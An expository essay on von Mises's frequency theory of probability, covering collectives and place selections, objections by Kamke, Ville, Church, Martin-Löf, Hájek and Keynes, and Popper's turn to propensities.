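Mixing means treating several outcomes as one. Suppose a loaded die shows the faces 1 to 6 with probabilities 1/21, 2/21 and so on up to 6/21, and we record each throw only as odd or even. The frequency of even throws is the sum of the frequencies of twos, fours and sixes, so its limit is the sum of their limits, which is the addition rule. Here that limit is 2/21 + 4/21 + 6/21 = 12/21, or 4/7. The new sequence is still random, because a place selection that changed the frequency of even throws would also change the frequency of at least one face.

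Von Mises complained that people often state the addition rule carelessly. A man can't both die in his fortieth year and marry in his forty-first, but adding the two probabilities doesn't give the probability that he will do one or the other. The first is a frequency among men entering their fortieth year and the second among men entering their forty-first, so they belong to different collectives. If 10 out of 1,000 men die in the first year and 99 of the 990 survivors marry in the second, adding 0.01 and 0.1 gives 0.11, but the correct figure is 109 out of 1,000, or 0.109.

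Partitioning means keeping only the members with certain outcomes. If we keep only the even throws of the loaded die, the share of sixes among them is 6/21 divided by 12/21, or 1/2. In general, we divide each remaining probability by the sum of the remaining probabilities, which is the rule for conditional probability. Partitioning isn't a place selection, because whether we keep a member depends on its own outcome. In 1919 von Mises therefore stated the second axiom in a stronger form. If we keep only the outcomes A and B, and then apply a place selection, the ratio of P(A) to P(B) must stay the same.

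For von Mises, a conditional probability is a frequency in a partitioned sequence, so he needed partitioning before he could write down the multiplication rule. Broad thought it "rather futile" to call partitioning a fundamental operation, since its rule follows from the multiplication rule. The derivation works in Keynes's notation, but Keynes's multiplication rule already contains the probability of one proposition given another.

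Combination means pairing the members of two collectives, such as simultaneous throws of a die and tosses of a coin. The pairs don't always form a collective. Broad reports von Mises's example of a weather measurement taken at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. every day. If a certain morning value was always followed by the same evening value when the moon was full, selecting only the days with a full moon could give different frequencies.

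Even when the pairs do form a collective, we can multiply the two probabilities only if the collectives are independent. If we draw a counter from a bag that holds one red, one white and one blue, and put it back before drawing a second, the probability of two reds is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If we keep the first counter out, the probability is zero. Von Mises called one collective independent of another if choosing members of the first by the outcomes in the second does not change the frequencies in the first. He thought that only a long series of observations could show whether collectives were independent.

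### Where the multiplication rule comes from

Von Mises didn't have to assume that successive games in a single collective are independent, because their independence follows from the second axiom. *Roots of Randomness* gives the proof for a coin, and it works the same way for a player who wins 60% of her games.

We can pair the games, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Choosing the odd-numbered games is a place selection, so in 10,000 pairs she wins the first game about 6,000 times. Choosing the even-numbered games that come straight after one of these wins is also a place selection, because it depends only on a game's position and an earlier outcome. She therefore wins about 60% of these 6,000 games, or 3,600. This means she wins both games in about 36% of the pairs, and in the limit the share is exactly 0.6 × 0.6.

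The multiplication rule fails for the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, where the frequency of ones is 1/2 but two ones never occur in a row. Von Mises argued that any theory of probability needs an axiom from which the rule follows. In Kolmogorov's theory, we assume that the games are independent, which means that their probabilities multiply. For two different coins, von Mises has to assume independence too.

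*Roots of Randomness* also contains an argument in the opposite direction. If our player wins 60% of the odd-numbered games and wins both games in 36% of the pairs, she must win 60% of the even-numbered games that follow an odd-numbered win. So anyone who takes probabilities to be limiting frequencies, and multiplies them in this way, has already accepted that this place selection leaves the limiting frequency unchanged. This is a good reason to think a frequency theory needs some randomness axiom. It doesn't show that the sequence must be immune to every place selection, since any one calculation uses only a few.

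### Sets of three games

Von Mises used an example to show how the operations work together. Two players play sets of three games, and whoever wins at least two games wins the set. Let p be the probability that the first player wins a game, and let q = 1 − p.

We first use selection to form three collectives: games 1, 4, 7, …, games 2, 5, 8, … and games 3, 6, 9, …. We then combine them into triples. The probability that she wins all three games is p³, and each of the three ways to win exactly two has probability p²q. Mixing these four outcomes gives the probability that she wins the set:

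p³ + 3p²q.

If p is 0.6, this is 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648.

So far the classical theory gives the same answer, though von Mises considered its derivation incomplete. But real players stop when one of them has won the first two games, and the next game they play belongs to the next set. Suppose the first twelve games go as follows, where 1 is a win for the first player:

| Way of counting | Games | Sets |
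|---|---|---|
| Always three games | 101, 001, 100, 111 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stop when decided | 101, 00, 11, 00, 11, 1… | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … |

The two ways of counting give different sequences of sets. Everybody expects the first player to win 64.8% of the sets either way, since an extra game can't change the winner of a set that is already decided. But stopping a set early changes which games belong to every later set, and von Mises asked what principle lets us conclude that the limiting frequencies are equal.

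The existence of limiting frequencies isn't enough. Suppose the results repeat the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for ever, so that the first player wins 40% of the games. She wins 40% of the sets if the players always play three games, but 50% if they stop early.

In a collective the two frequencies must be equal, because whether a game is the first in its set depends only on the results of earlier games. Choosing the first game of every set is therefore a place selection, and she wins a proportion p of those games. She also wins a proportion p of the second games that follow a win, for the same reason, so she wins the first two games in a proportion p² of the sets. In a further 2p²q of the sets, she loses one of the first two games and wins the third. The total is p² + 2p²q, which is 0.36 + 0.288 = 0.648 when p is 0.6. Since p + q = 1, this expression always equals p³ + 3p²q.

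Von Mises went too far when he claimed that the problem was "completely inaccessible" to every other approach. One such approach was that of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who regarded probabilities as physical magnitudes that we measure by frequencies. Von Mises asked why the frequencies in the two sequences of sets should measure the same magnitude, and we can't answer that from physical facts alone. But we can answer it in Kolmogorov's theory if we assume that the games are independent. Each set then has a probability of 0.648 under either way of counting, and by the strong law of large numbers, both frequencies converge to 0.648 with probability 1. The problem does require an assumption that rules out patterns, but independence can serve as well as von Mises's axiom.

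### Infinite sequences

Von Mises answered the objection that nobody has observed an infinite sequence by pointing out that nobody has observed an infinite straight line either, and geometry still relies on them. We couldn't define parallel lines using only finite segments, because two segments may fail to meet just by being short. *Roots of Randomness* stresses that he used infinite sequences for their technical advantages and wanted people to judge the theory by what it predicts about finite ones.

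Von Mises got these predictions by cutting an infinite sequence into blocks, as Vovk points out. For a fair coin, the probability that between 49% and 51% of 10,000 tosses land heads is about 0.95. On von Mises's theory, this means that if we divide an endless series of tosses into blocks of 10,000, about 95% of the blocks will have a share of heads in that range. The classical theory gives the same number but defines it as a ratio of equally possible cases. Broad agreed with von Mises that we can't infer how often something will happen from such a ratio without a premise about frequencies.

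### Von Mises on Kolmogorov's axioms

Kolmogorov visited von Mises in Berlin in March 1931, two years before publishing his own axioms. In a letter to a friend that day, he called the principles of von Mises's theory "somewhat fluffy" (quoted in Siegmund-Schultze, 2023, *Dispute and agreement between two pioneers of modern probability and mathematical statistics*). In a review the next year, he insisted on the need for "pure axiomatics".

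Von Mises was willing to accept all of Kolmogorov's axioms, but only as part of his own theory. He thought they describe the distribution within a single collective but don't define probability. Kolmogorov left the term undefined, whereas von Mises defined it as a limiting frequency. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the axioms follow from this definition, because relative frequencies can't be negative, the frequencies of all the outcomes add up to 1, and the frequencies of exclusive outcomes add.

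If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as when we measure a length on a continuous scale, we can't require every set of outcomes to have a limiting frequency. Von Mises agreed that we then need extra conditions like Kolmogorov's, and he was prepared to add countable additivity as an axiom.

He objected more strongly to replacing his first axiom with a statement about probability zero. On this view, a fair die could produce any sequence, even an endless run of sixes, but the sequences in which the frequency of sixes doesn't tend to 1/6 have a total probability of zero. Von Mises pointed out that this depends on how we assign probabilities to sequences. Suppose we write 1 for a six and 0 for any other face. Émile Borel had shown that, on one common assignment, almost all sequences of zeros and ones have a limiting frequency of 1/2. It would then be almost certain that half of a fair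 die's throws are sixes. To get 1/6, we have to give a six a probability of 1/6 on each throw, and we still need to explain what that number means. Von Mises compared speaking of probability zero without specifying the assignment to giving a length as 3 without naming the unit.

Most mathematicians came to prefer Kolmogorov's axioms, which are simpler to work with, and nobody now does probability theory with von Mises's four operations. But Kolmogorov continued to follow von Mises on how to apply the mathematics. According to Siegmund-Schultze, Kolmogorov wrote in 1963 that anyone applying the theory to actual chance events has to rely on some version of the frequency idea, and he credited von Mises with showing that this was unavoidable.

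## Objections to the frequency definition

At a 1937 conference in Geneva, Fréchet reviewed the objections that critics had raised against von Mises's theory since 1919. Von Mises wasn't there and answered in writing. According to *Roots of Randomness*, his answers made little difference, and critics have mostly repeated Fréchet's list ever since. Those objections mainly concern the mathematics of collectives. Philosophers have raised others that would apply even if the mathematics were perfect.

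### Whether collectives exist

If any list of positions counts as a place selection, no sequence in which the frequency of 1s lies strictly between 0 and 1 is a collective. Suppose a sequence begins 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The list 2, 3, 5, 8, … selects only the 1s. Every sequence with infinitely many 1s has a list like this, and the frequency of 1s among the selected members is 1. The German mathematician Erich Kamke made this argument in a report to the German Mathematical Society, and Fréchet repeated it in Geneva as an obvious point.

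Von Mises replied that we could list the positions of the 1s only by looking at the outcomes, which a place selection must not do. Kamke would have said that this list exists among all the possible lists of whole numbers, whether or not anyone has looked. *Roots of Randomness* traces the dispute to a disagreement about mathematics. Kamke thought of all infinite sequences as already existing, while von Mises thought of a collective as forming one outcome at a time, so there is never a complete list of its 1s to select with. Whether a selection is legitimate also depends on where it came from. We may choose tosses of one coin by tossing another, but not by copying the same list of positions from the first coin's results.

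This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't specify which rules are place selections. Popper, Reichenbach and Copeland each proposed using only rules that keep every member that comes straight after a certain pattern, such as 1, 1, 0. These rules are too weak to rule out some predictable sequences. The English mathematician David Champernowne wrote down 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, then all the three-digit strings, and so on, and ran the digits together. Every rule of this kind gives a limiting frequency of 1/2 for the 1s in this sequence, yet anyone who knows how the sequence is built can predict every digit.

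Wald left the choice of place selection rules open. He proved that for any countable set of these rules (one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3, …) and any probability p, there are uncountably many sequences that have limiting frequency p, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that one of the rules picks out.

If a coin lands heads with probability p, the infinite sequences of tosses that fail a given rule have a total probability of zero. This follows from the strong law of large numbers, because choosing which tosses to bet on doesn't change the chance of heads on any of them. The union of countably many sets with probability zero also has probability zero, so almost every sequence passes all the rules in a countable set. The argument fails for the set of all possible lists, which is uncountable, as Kamke's objection shows it must.

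Von Mises treated the "probability" in this proof as only a measure of the size of a set of sequences. For him, the proof therefore showed that collectives are possible, but did not explain why real coins and dice behave like them. He still relied on experience for the claim that they do.

Von Mises was satisfied with Wald's theorem because any one problem involves only a few selections. In his later work he treated the randomness axiom as an agreement to assume, in each problem, that the selections needed there don't change the frequencies. *Roots of Randomness* objects that the outcomes don't depend on which calculation we later choose. We could have chosen a different calculation, so the selections needed for that one must not change the frequencies either.

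In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed a natural limit on selection rules. He allowed only the rules that a computer program could apply, given the outcomes so far, and he allowed all of those. Every program is a finite text, so there are only countably many such rules, and Wald's theorem guarantees that suitable sequences exist. Kamke's list is excluded, because no program can print the positions of the 1s in such a sequence. If one could, we could use it as a selection rule that picks only 1s, and the sequence would no longer meet the requirement that selection leave the frequency unchanged.

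Church's definition leaves out some selections that von Mises needed. To calculate the probability that two coins both land heads, we have to assume that selecting tosses of one coin by the results of the other doesn't change the first coin's frequency of heads, and those results don't come from a program. *Roots of Randomness* concludes that the selection must be physically independent of the outcomes, and that computability is only one way to ensure this. That seems right, but physical independence is much harder to define than computability.

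### Ville's theorem

The French mathematician Jean Ville found a more serious problem, which he described in a 1939 book. For any countable set of place selections, he could construct a sequence of heads and tails that passes all of them, but in which the frequency of heads approaches 1/2 without ever falling below it.

A fair coin can behave like this for a while. The probability that heads never fall behind is about 8% in 100 tosses, 0.8% in 10,000 and 0.08% in a million. For an endless series it is zero. The law of the iterated logarithm describes more exactly what a fair coin does instead. With probability 1, the number of heads in n tosses exceeds n/2 infinitely often by almost

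√(½ n ln ln n),

and falls short of n/2 infinitely often by almost as much. For a million tosses this is about 1,146. Ville's sequence violates the law, since heads never fall short at all.

A gambler can also get rich by betting on this sequence. Suppose she starts with £1 and bets £1 on heads at every toss, at even odds. She always has £1 plus the number by which heads lead tails, which is never negative, so she never runs out of money. If the set of selections includes some simple ones, her winnings also eventually pass every limit. Otherwise there would be a highest lead that heads reached infinitely often, and from some point on, every toss made at that lead would land tails. A rule that selected those tosses would then give a limiting frequency of heads of zero instead of one half, which the sequence was built to prevent. Her winnings can grow without limit even though half the tosses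 are heads in the limit, because the lead can keep growing while becoming a negligible share of the total.

Von Mises wrote that he accepted the theorem but didn't see it as an objection. He had already allowed an outcome with probability zero to occur infinitely often, and in that case the frequency can only approach its limit from above. For example, if the 1s in a sequence are at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, their frequency is always positive but tends to zero. He also used infinite sequences only to make predictions about finite ones. A version of the law of the iterated logarithm for long finite series follows from his axioms. Kolmogorov had written that only the finite version was meaningful.

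*Roots of Randomness* adds, following a suggestion of Wald's, that Ville's sequence passes some tests too easily. On this sequence, every toss picked by the rule "bet whenever heads and tails are level" must be heads. The sequence still passes because heads and tails are level only finitely often, and the test checks only infinite subsequences. If every rule had to pick infinitely many tosses, some computable rules would force the lead to swing between heads and tails, as the law requires. But we can't require this of all computable rules, because some pairs of them can't both pick infinitely many tosses from the same sequence.

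Von Mises's reply protects his theory as a way of predicting finite series, but it is less successful against the objection about gambling systems. Place selections don't cover every such system. *Roots of Randomness* grants this but calls it "of no consequence". The omission matters because von Mises's evidence for his second axiom was that gambling systems fail. Systems that vary the stake or tell gamblers when to stop fail too, so an axiom about place selections alone captures only part of this experience.

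### Martin-Löf's definition

In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf gave a definition of randomness that excludes Ville's sequences. He began with a probability measure, a function that assigns probabilities to sets of infinite sequences. For a fair coin, the set of sequences that start with three heads has probability 1/8.

A test is a list of sets of sequences U₁, U₂, U₃, …, where Uₙ has a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. A program must be able to list, for each set, the opening runs of outcomes that put a sequence in that set. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set on the list, and it is random if it passes every such test.

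We can detect an endless run of heads by letting Uₙ contain the sequences that start with n heads. To detect Ville's sequences, we can let Uₙ contain the sequences in which heads never fall behind tails in the first k tosses, with k large enough that the probability of Uₙ is at most 2⁻ⁿ. For U₇ the limit is 1/128, which requires about 10,400 tosses. Ville's sequences belong to all these sets and therefore fail the test.

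There are only countably many tests, so the set of random sequences has probability 1. Each random sequence obeys the strong law of large numbers and the law of the iterated logarithm, and keeps the same limiting frequencies under all of Church's selection rules.

But Martin-Löf's definition of a random sequence starts from a given probability measure. This reverses the order in von Mises's slogan, "first the collective, then the probability". If we have to understand the measure first, the definition can't explain what a probability is.

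A frequentist could try to escape this circle by treating the measure as pure mathematics, as von Mises did with Wald's proof. No sequence is random for two different values of p, so we could define the probability of heads as the value for which the actual sequence is random. But the frequentist would then have to explain why an actual sequence should avoid sets of measure zero, without saying that falling into one is improbable. Von Mises was in a better position, because if a calculation based on certain place selections gives the wrong answer, we learn that one of our assumptions about them was false. *Roots of Randomness* argues that we cannot check a definition like Martin-Löf's in any similar way.

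Ville's own remedy was to replace place selections with betting strategies, and some probabilists have built a theory on this idea. *Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) describes a version in which a forecaster gives probabilities for each outcome in advance. An imaginary sceptic starts with £1 and bets at the odds those probabilities imply, without ever going into debt. On a scale that Vovk takes from Jeffreys, the evidence against the forecaster is decisive if the sceptic's capital rises above £100. Ville proved that if the forecaster's probabilities are correct, the probability of the sceptic's capital ever reaching £100 is at most 1%.

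Frequencies then follow. Suppose the forecaster says 1/2 for heads on each of 10,000 tosses. The sceptic has a strategy that is certain to turn £1 into at least £100 unless the share of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For a million tosses, the range is 0.49 to 0.51. Vovk doesn't need infinite sequences or limits for this, but he does rely on a betting version of Cournot's principle. The original principle, named after the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, is that we shouldn't expect an event of very small probability to happen if we specified it in advance. Vovk can therefore predict the frequencies that von Mises wanted to predict without defining probability as a frequency.

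### Actual and hypothetical frequencies

Even if collectives are mathematically sound, every actual series of coin tosses is finite. Alan Hájek's *"Mises Redux"—Redux* (1997) gives fifteen arguments against identifying probability with the frequency in an actual, finite series, and his *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009) gives another fifteen against using a hypothetical infinite series.

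If probability is the frequency in an actual series, a coin that is never tossed has no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed only once has a probability of 0 or 1. For a coin tossed ten times in total, only eleven values are possible. A coin tossed an odd number of times in total cannot be fair, although one more toss could make it fair.

The frequency definition also makes independence depend on the number of trials. Suppose we throw a coin and a die 101 times each, in pairs. Heads and a six are independent only if the frequency of both together equals the product of their separate frequencies. If each result happened at least once but not every time, this would require 101 to divide the product of two smaller positive whole numbers, which is impossible because 101 is prime. The two results then can't be independent under this definition, however far apart we throw the coin and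 the die.

Von Mises could accept all of this, because he didn't identify probability with a finite frequency. A finite frequency may be all we want in some applications, such as a report of last year's death rate, but it fails as an account of the probability that a coin will land heads.

The hypothetical version defines probability as the limiting frequency that would result if the series went on forever. Hájek objects that this abandons the main attraction of the frequency theory, its close connection with observation. We have to imagine a coin that never wears out, in a universe that never ends, and it isn't clear that there is any fact about how the tosses would go. A fair coin could land heads every time, and we can't exclude this case by saying that it almost certainly wouldn't happen, because that statement already uses the concept of probability we are trying to define.

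In *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws* (2023), Jeffrey Barrett and Eddy Keming Chen suggest one way to exclude the endless run of heads. A probabilistic law of nature could allow only those histories of the world that have the right frequencies and a random order in a sense like Martin-Löf's. An endless run of heads from a fair coin would then be physically impossible, not just improbable. This would make the connection between laws and frequencies as strong as von Mises could have wanted. But a world in which people toss only finitely many coins has no infinite sequence for such a law to restrict.

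The best defence of von Mises is that his collective was a mathematical model of a long record, as a perfect sphere is a model of a ball, and not a prediction about an imaginary universe. This answers the objection that a real coin would wear out before it could be tossed forever. We still need to know why a model with a limit of 1/2 is better than one with a limit of 0.51 for a coin that someone will toss only fifty times. The fifty results won't settle this, and if the answer is something physical about the coin, then that physical fact determines the probability, rather than the limiting frequency.

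### Limits and finite data

Any finite run of throws is compatible with any limiting frequency. Broad asked what justifies inferring the limit from the throws we have seen. He also pointed out how sweeping the randomness axiom is, since it denies that any rule would pick out a subsequence with a different limit. He thought that any good reason to believe such claims about limits and randomness must rest on principles of probability in some other sense, presumably a logical one. This wouldn't make von Mises's definition wrong, but he would be relying on the kind of probability he had refused to discuss.

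Von Mises pointed out that velocity and density are also limits, and that physicists measure them without difficulty. The comparison only partly works. A physicist who times a car over a hundredth of a second can bound the error by assuming that the car's speed hardly changes in that time. No number of tosses bounds the difference between the frequency so far and the limit, unless we add an assumption about how probable a large difference is.

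Von Mises's version of Bayes's theorem lets us draw conclusions about a large collection of dice, but his definition of probability doesn't let us turn them into a probability for a single die. Suppose each of an enormous number of dice has shown 1,000 sixes in 6,000 throws. Broad explains that, by this theorem, the overwhelming majority of these dice have limiting frequencies of sixes close to 1/6 if the numbers of dice and throws are large enough. He thought this result was of the utmost importance for applying the theory. To use it, we also have to assume that the collection has stable limiting frequencies.

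The limiting frequency may not exist. Suppose a machine produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. The frequency of heads keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it has no limit, and for von Mises the sequence has no probabilities. *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2024) keeps the definition in terms of frequencies but drops the requirement that they converge. It uses every value that the frequency comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, which here gives the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. The lowest and highest of these values serve as the lower and upper probabilities of heads.

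Their theory has its own rule for conditional probabilities, which matches one that other researchers had derived from rational betting. They also prove that we can construct sequences to fit the intervals we choose, so the intervals aren't an artificial addition. The extension is attractive and brings the frequency theory closer to Keynes's view that many probabilities have no single number. But it doesn't help with finite data, because a finite record is as compatible with a frequency that never converges as it is with any limit.

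The limit also depends on the order of the outcomes. If heads and tails alternate forever, the frequency of heads is 1/2. But we can rearrange the same tosses as two heads, one tail, two heads, one tail, and so on. Since there are infinitely many of each, every toss still gets a place, but the frequency of heads is now 2/3. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shuttles back and forth along an east-west track. Ordering the results by time might give a different limit from ordering them by position from west to east.

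The reply to Kamke works here too. To get a frequency of 2/3, we had to look at the outcomes before deciding where to put them. If we swap each pair of neighbouring tosses without looking, the limit stays the same. Likewise, if the position of the train has nothing to do with how the coin lands, a frequentist can reasonably assume that both orders give the same limit. But this adds another assumption about independence, which is less natural for collections with no obvious order, such as the molecules in a gas.

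### The reference class problem

One event can belong to many classes with different frequencies. Broad asks how probable it is that a Mr Smith, who turned 40 in 1937, will live to 41. Smith is English and European, and he may also be a Yorkshireman, an Etonian and a member of the Plymouth Brethren. Each class has its own death rate. If we keep adding details, we reach a class in which Smith is the only known member, and that class has no meaningful frequency.

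Keynes had made this his main objection to the frequency theory in 1921. He knew of no thorough supporters of the theory outside England, and he directed his criticism at the English logician John Venn, whose *Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866. Venn took the probability of an event to be the proportion of similar events that have the characteristic in question. Keynes admired the simplicity of this definition, which involves no mysterious relations or appeals to intuition and makes probabilities ordinary numbers. He also recognised that Venn had deliberately left out induction, testimony and memory, so it was useless to complain about their absence.

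Venn sometimes wrote as if his theory could tell us what to expect, but Keynes thought it couldn't. Venn admitted that one event may belong to several classes with different frequencies, and that we have to choose between them on grounds other than frequency. His only advice was to use a class that is neither too large nor too small. Keynes suggested that it is often reasonable to prefer one frequency to another, and that the reasons for doing so are part of logic.

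His example was the historian Edward Gibbon, who used tables of vital statistics to work out how long he could expect to live. The tables gave a precise answer, but if Gibbon had called in a doctor, that precision would have become useless. His prospects would have looked better or worse than before, and he could no longer have calculated them to within a day or a week.

Keynes also quoted Gibbon against the French naturalist Buffon, who had argued that we can ignore any probability below about 1 in 10,000. Buffon reasoned that a man of 56 has this chance of dying within a day, and healthy men of that age don't worry about it. Gibbon asked whether we would feel easy if a lottery were held to choose someone to be killed at once, and our name was on one of the 10,000 tickets. A healthy man can ignore the figure for his age because he knows he is healthy and the figure doesn't take that into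 account, but he has no such knowledge about the lottery.

Keynes then constructed a stronger frequency theory than Venn's, using suggestions from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. In this version the classes consist of propositions, and the probability of a proposition is the share of true propositions in its class. The evidence determines which class to use. Keynes objected that a proposition belongs to innumerable classes, and we can't use the evidence to choose one until we have judged which parts of it are relevant. We can't just use the narrowest class, because many of the details that narrow it have nothing to do with the question. He didn't see how anyone could define relevance in terms of frequencies.

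Wesley Salmon later defined a detail as relevant to an outcome in a class if dividing the class by that detail changes the outcome's frequency. Suppose 30 out of 10,000 men aged 40 die within the year. If 18 of the dead are among the 3,000 smokers, the death rate is 6 per 1,000 for smokers and about 1.7 per 1,000 for the rest, so smoking is relevant. If men born in odd and even months die at the same rate, whether the month is odd or even is irrelevant. Salmon recommended using the broadest class that no relevant detail can divide further.

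This is a good answer to Keynes's question about the meaning of relevance, and it uses the same idea as von Mises's randomness axiom. It is often hard to apply because we seldom have statistics for every detail that might matter. A deeper difficulty is that if causes completely determine when each man dies, we can always divide a class further until either everyone in it dies or everyone in it survives, which leaves only probabilities of 0 and 1.

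Keynes's other objection was that a frequency theorist can't do some simple calculations. Suppose 30% of men have black hair, 8% are colour-blind, and we know of no connection between the two. To find the probability that a man has at least one of these characteristics, Keynes would treat them as independent on our evidence and calculate 0.30 + 0.08 − 0.024 = 0.356. On the frequency theory, the answer depends on how many men have both, which we don't know. It could be anything from 0.30, if all colour-blind men have black hair, to 0.38, if none do. Keynes considered this a serious defect because we rarely know how far two classes overlap. But the statistics imply only that range, and someone who needs the actual proportion would be unwise to rely on 0.356 without checking.

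Von Mises held that one event can belong to several collectives and have a different probability in each. He saw no conflict in this and did not look for a single correct class. Broad pointed out that a Keynesian is in a similar position. For someone who thinks that Smith has a probability of surviving, Smith's membership in many classes shows only that we must always say which evidence we mean. Hájek went further, arguing in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that most other interpretations face some version of the problem. Keynes's theory does face one, but Keynes at least recommended using all the relevant evidence we have.

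### Single events

As Broad noted, it follows directly from von Mises's definition of probability that Smith has no probability of surviving. This would be true even if Smith belonged to only one class. The probability of a six with a certain die is how often it comes up in the whole series of throws, so under this definition it makes no sense to ask how probable a six is on the next throw.

Broad thought that the frequency theory fits human lives even less well than dice. We can imagine throwing the same die forever, but each man dies only once, and only a finite number of Englishmen turned 40 in 1937. It is therefore hard to regard an infinite sequence of such men as an idealisation of anything.

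A company that insures 100,000 men of Smith's age can set its premiums by the death rate. It doesn't need a probability that Smith will die, because it doesn't matter to the company which of the men die. But Smith's decision whether to buy a policy concerns a single case. Charles Peirce gave an extreme example of such a decision in 1878. A man must draw one card from either a pack of 25 red cards and one black or a pack of 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. Everyone would choose the mostly red pack, but he will draw only once, so it is unclear why the results of a long series of draws should matter to him.

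Peirce answered that the man has to care about more than his own fate. If he identifies with an unlimited community of people who face such choices, he will want them all to follow the rule that succeeds most often. Hans Reichenbach said that we treat the single case as if it had the frequency of its class, and that we do best in the long run if we always bet this way. Both give a good reason for having a policy, but neither gives the man, who has no long run, a reason that concerns this card.

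Keynes didn't have a complete answer to this either. He conceded that acting on probabilities isn't certain to bring success, even in general, and that such a course "has nothing to recommend it but its probability", but he judged it rational to be guided by probability. On Keynes's theory, the man can at least say that his evidence supports "this card will be red" more strongly if he draws from the mostly red pack, while on von Mises's theory he can't say anything about this card. Popper wanted to say something about the card that didn't depend on the man's evidence, so he attributed the probability to the physical arrangement that produces the draw.

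## Popper: probability as a tendency of the experimental arrangement

Popper came to this idea from a frequency theory of his own, which he set out in 1934. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) keeps that text unchanged and adds his second thoughts in footnotes. Like von Mises, he assigned probabilities only to outcomes in random sequences, but he wanted to drop the axiom that frequencies converge. He thought a theory of chance should explain why individually unpredictable throws produce stable frequencies, and that this axiom just assumes they do.

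In place of a limit, Popper used a "middle frequency", which is any value that the relative frequency comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Every infinite sequence of heads and tails has at least one. The machine whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length has an interval of them, from 1/3 to 2/3. Popper called a sequence random if exactly one of its middle frequencies is still a middle frequency of the selected tosses whenever we select tosses by the outcomes just before them. That value is the probability. The machine's sequence is not random, because nearly all the tosses that follow a head are heads. From this definition he derived the law of large numbers. Almost all long stretches of a random sequence have a frequency close to the probability, even if the relative frequency over the whole sequence has no limit.

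### Why no observation refutes a probability

Popper's best-known idea is that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it, as a black swan would contradict "all swans are white". But no finite series of tosses would contradict "the probability of heads is 1/2". A thousand heads in a row is extremely improbable on this hypothesis, but we should expect it eventually in an endless series. Repeated runs of this kind wouldn't contradict the hypothesis either, since they may all be parts of one longer and even less typical run.

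The hypothesis implies, for example, that after any toss there will be another head at some point. But that head might not come for a billion tosses, so we can never observe that the prediction has failed. Popper admitted that this looked fatal to his account of science, because physicists do test hypotheses about probabilities and reject some of them.

He also saw that someone who uses probabilities without restriction can explain anything. If particles moved at random and the world lasted long enough, there would almost certainly be a period in which they all happened to move as the law of gravity requires, and we could explain gravity by saying that we live in that period. Popper called such explanations metaphysical and thought them worthless to science, because we could give them whatever we observed.

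### The rule about accidents

Popper's answer was a methodological rule that physicists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. The molecules of a gas might for a moment all move into one half of their container. A physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could never rule out an observational error. Such events are still possible under Popper's rule, but if physicists can produce a deviation at will, they must reject the probability hypothesis that makes it so improbable.

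To apply the rule, we must decide which probabilities are small enough to neglect. Popper argued that for a gas the exact choice hardly matters. Suppose there are 10²⁰ molecules, each equally likely to be in either half of the container. If we neglect probabilities below one in a thousand, the share in the left half must lie within about 1.6 ten-billionths of 1/2. If we neglect only those below one in a million, the margin is about 2.4 ten-billionths. No instrument could detect the difference between these margins, so the precision of the measurement limits the test whichever threshold we choose.

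This doesn't work for a coin tossed 100 times. Neglecting probabilities below one in a thousand allows from 34 to 66 heads, and neglecting those below one in a million allows from 26 to 74. Whether 70 heads refutes the hypothesis that the coin is fair therefore depends on which threshold we choose. In 1934 Popper wrote that such cases reduce to the case of the gas "without much difficulty". In a later footnote he doubted those words, and in another he left it to mathematical statistics to determine how good an approximation has to be.

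We also have to choose how many repetitions make a deviation reproducible and what kind of deviation counts. Every particular series of 100 tosses has the same tiny probability, so we can't reject a hypothesis just because something improbable happened. Popper had in mind systematic deviations, such as an excess that is always in the same direction, but someone has to say in advance what counts as systematic. These choices don't make the rule unreasonable, but they do mean that observations refute a probability hypothesis only together with a decision, as Popper accepted.

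### The loaded die

In 1934 Popper also disagreed with von Mises about single events. Miller (2007) explains in *Tres pasos de las frecuencias a las propensiones* that Popper allowed a single event to have a probability as a member of a sequence, defined as the frequency in that sequence. Popper's main argument for propensities attacks this definition. It appears in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper, 1983), most of which he wrote between 1951 and 1956.

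Suppose long experience shows that a loaded die lands six a quarter of the time. We make a very long series of throws with it, but use a fair die for three of them. In 10,000 throws we should expect 9,997/4 + 3/6 = 2,499.75 sixes, so the frequency is still practically 1/4. Under the 1934 definition, every throw in the series then has a probability of 1/4 of landing six. But the three throws with the fair die surely have a probability of 1/6.

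A frequency theorist might reply that these three throws also belong to a second sequence, made up of throws with a fair die, in which the frequency of sixes is 1/6. Popper wrote that he would once have said this himself. But the second sequence is mostly imaginary, because only three such throws take place, and the frequency of sixes among them can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Since the throws belong to both sequences, the theorist has to explain why the imaginary one gives the right probability and the actual one doesn't. The only plausible explanation is that the die used for these three throws is fair.

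The frequency theorist must therefore require that the same generating conditions produce every member of a sequence. Popper thought this looked like a small change, and that most frequency theorists had taken it for granted. But it means that the generating conditions determine the probability. A throw has a 1/6 probability of landing six because of how someone makes it, even if nobody ever makes another throw like it. Popper concluded that the probability is a property of the conditions, a tendency to produce sixes with that frequency.

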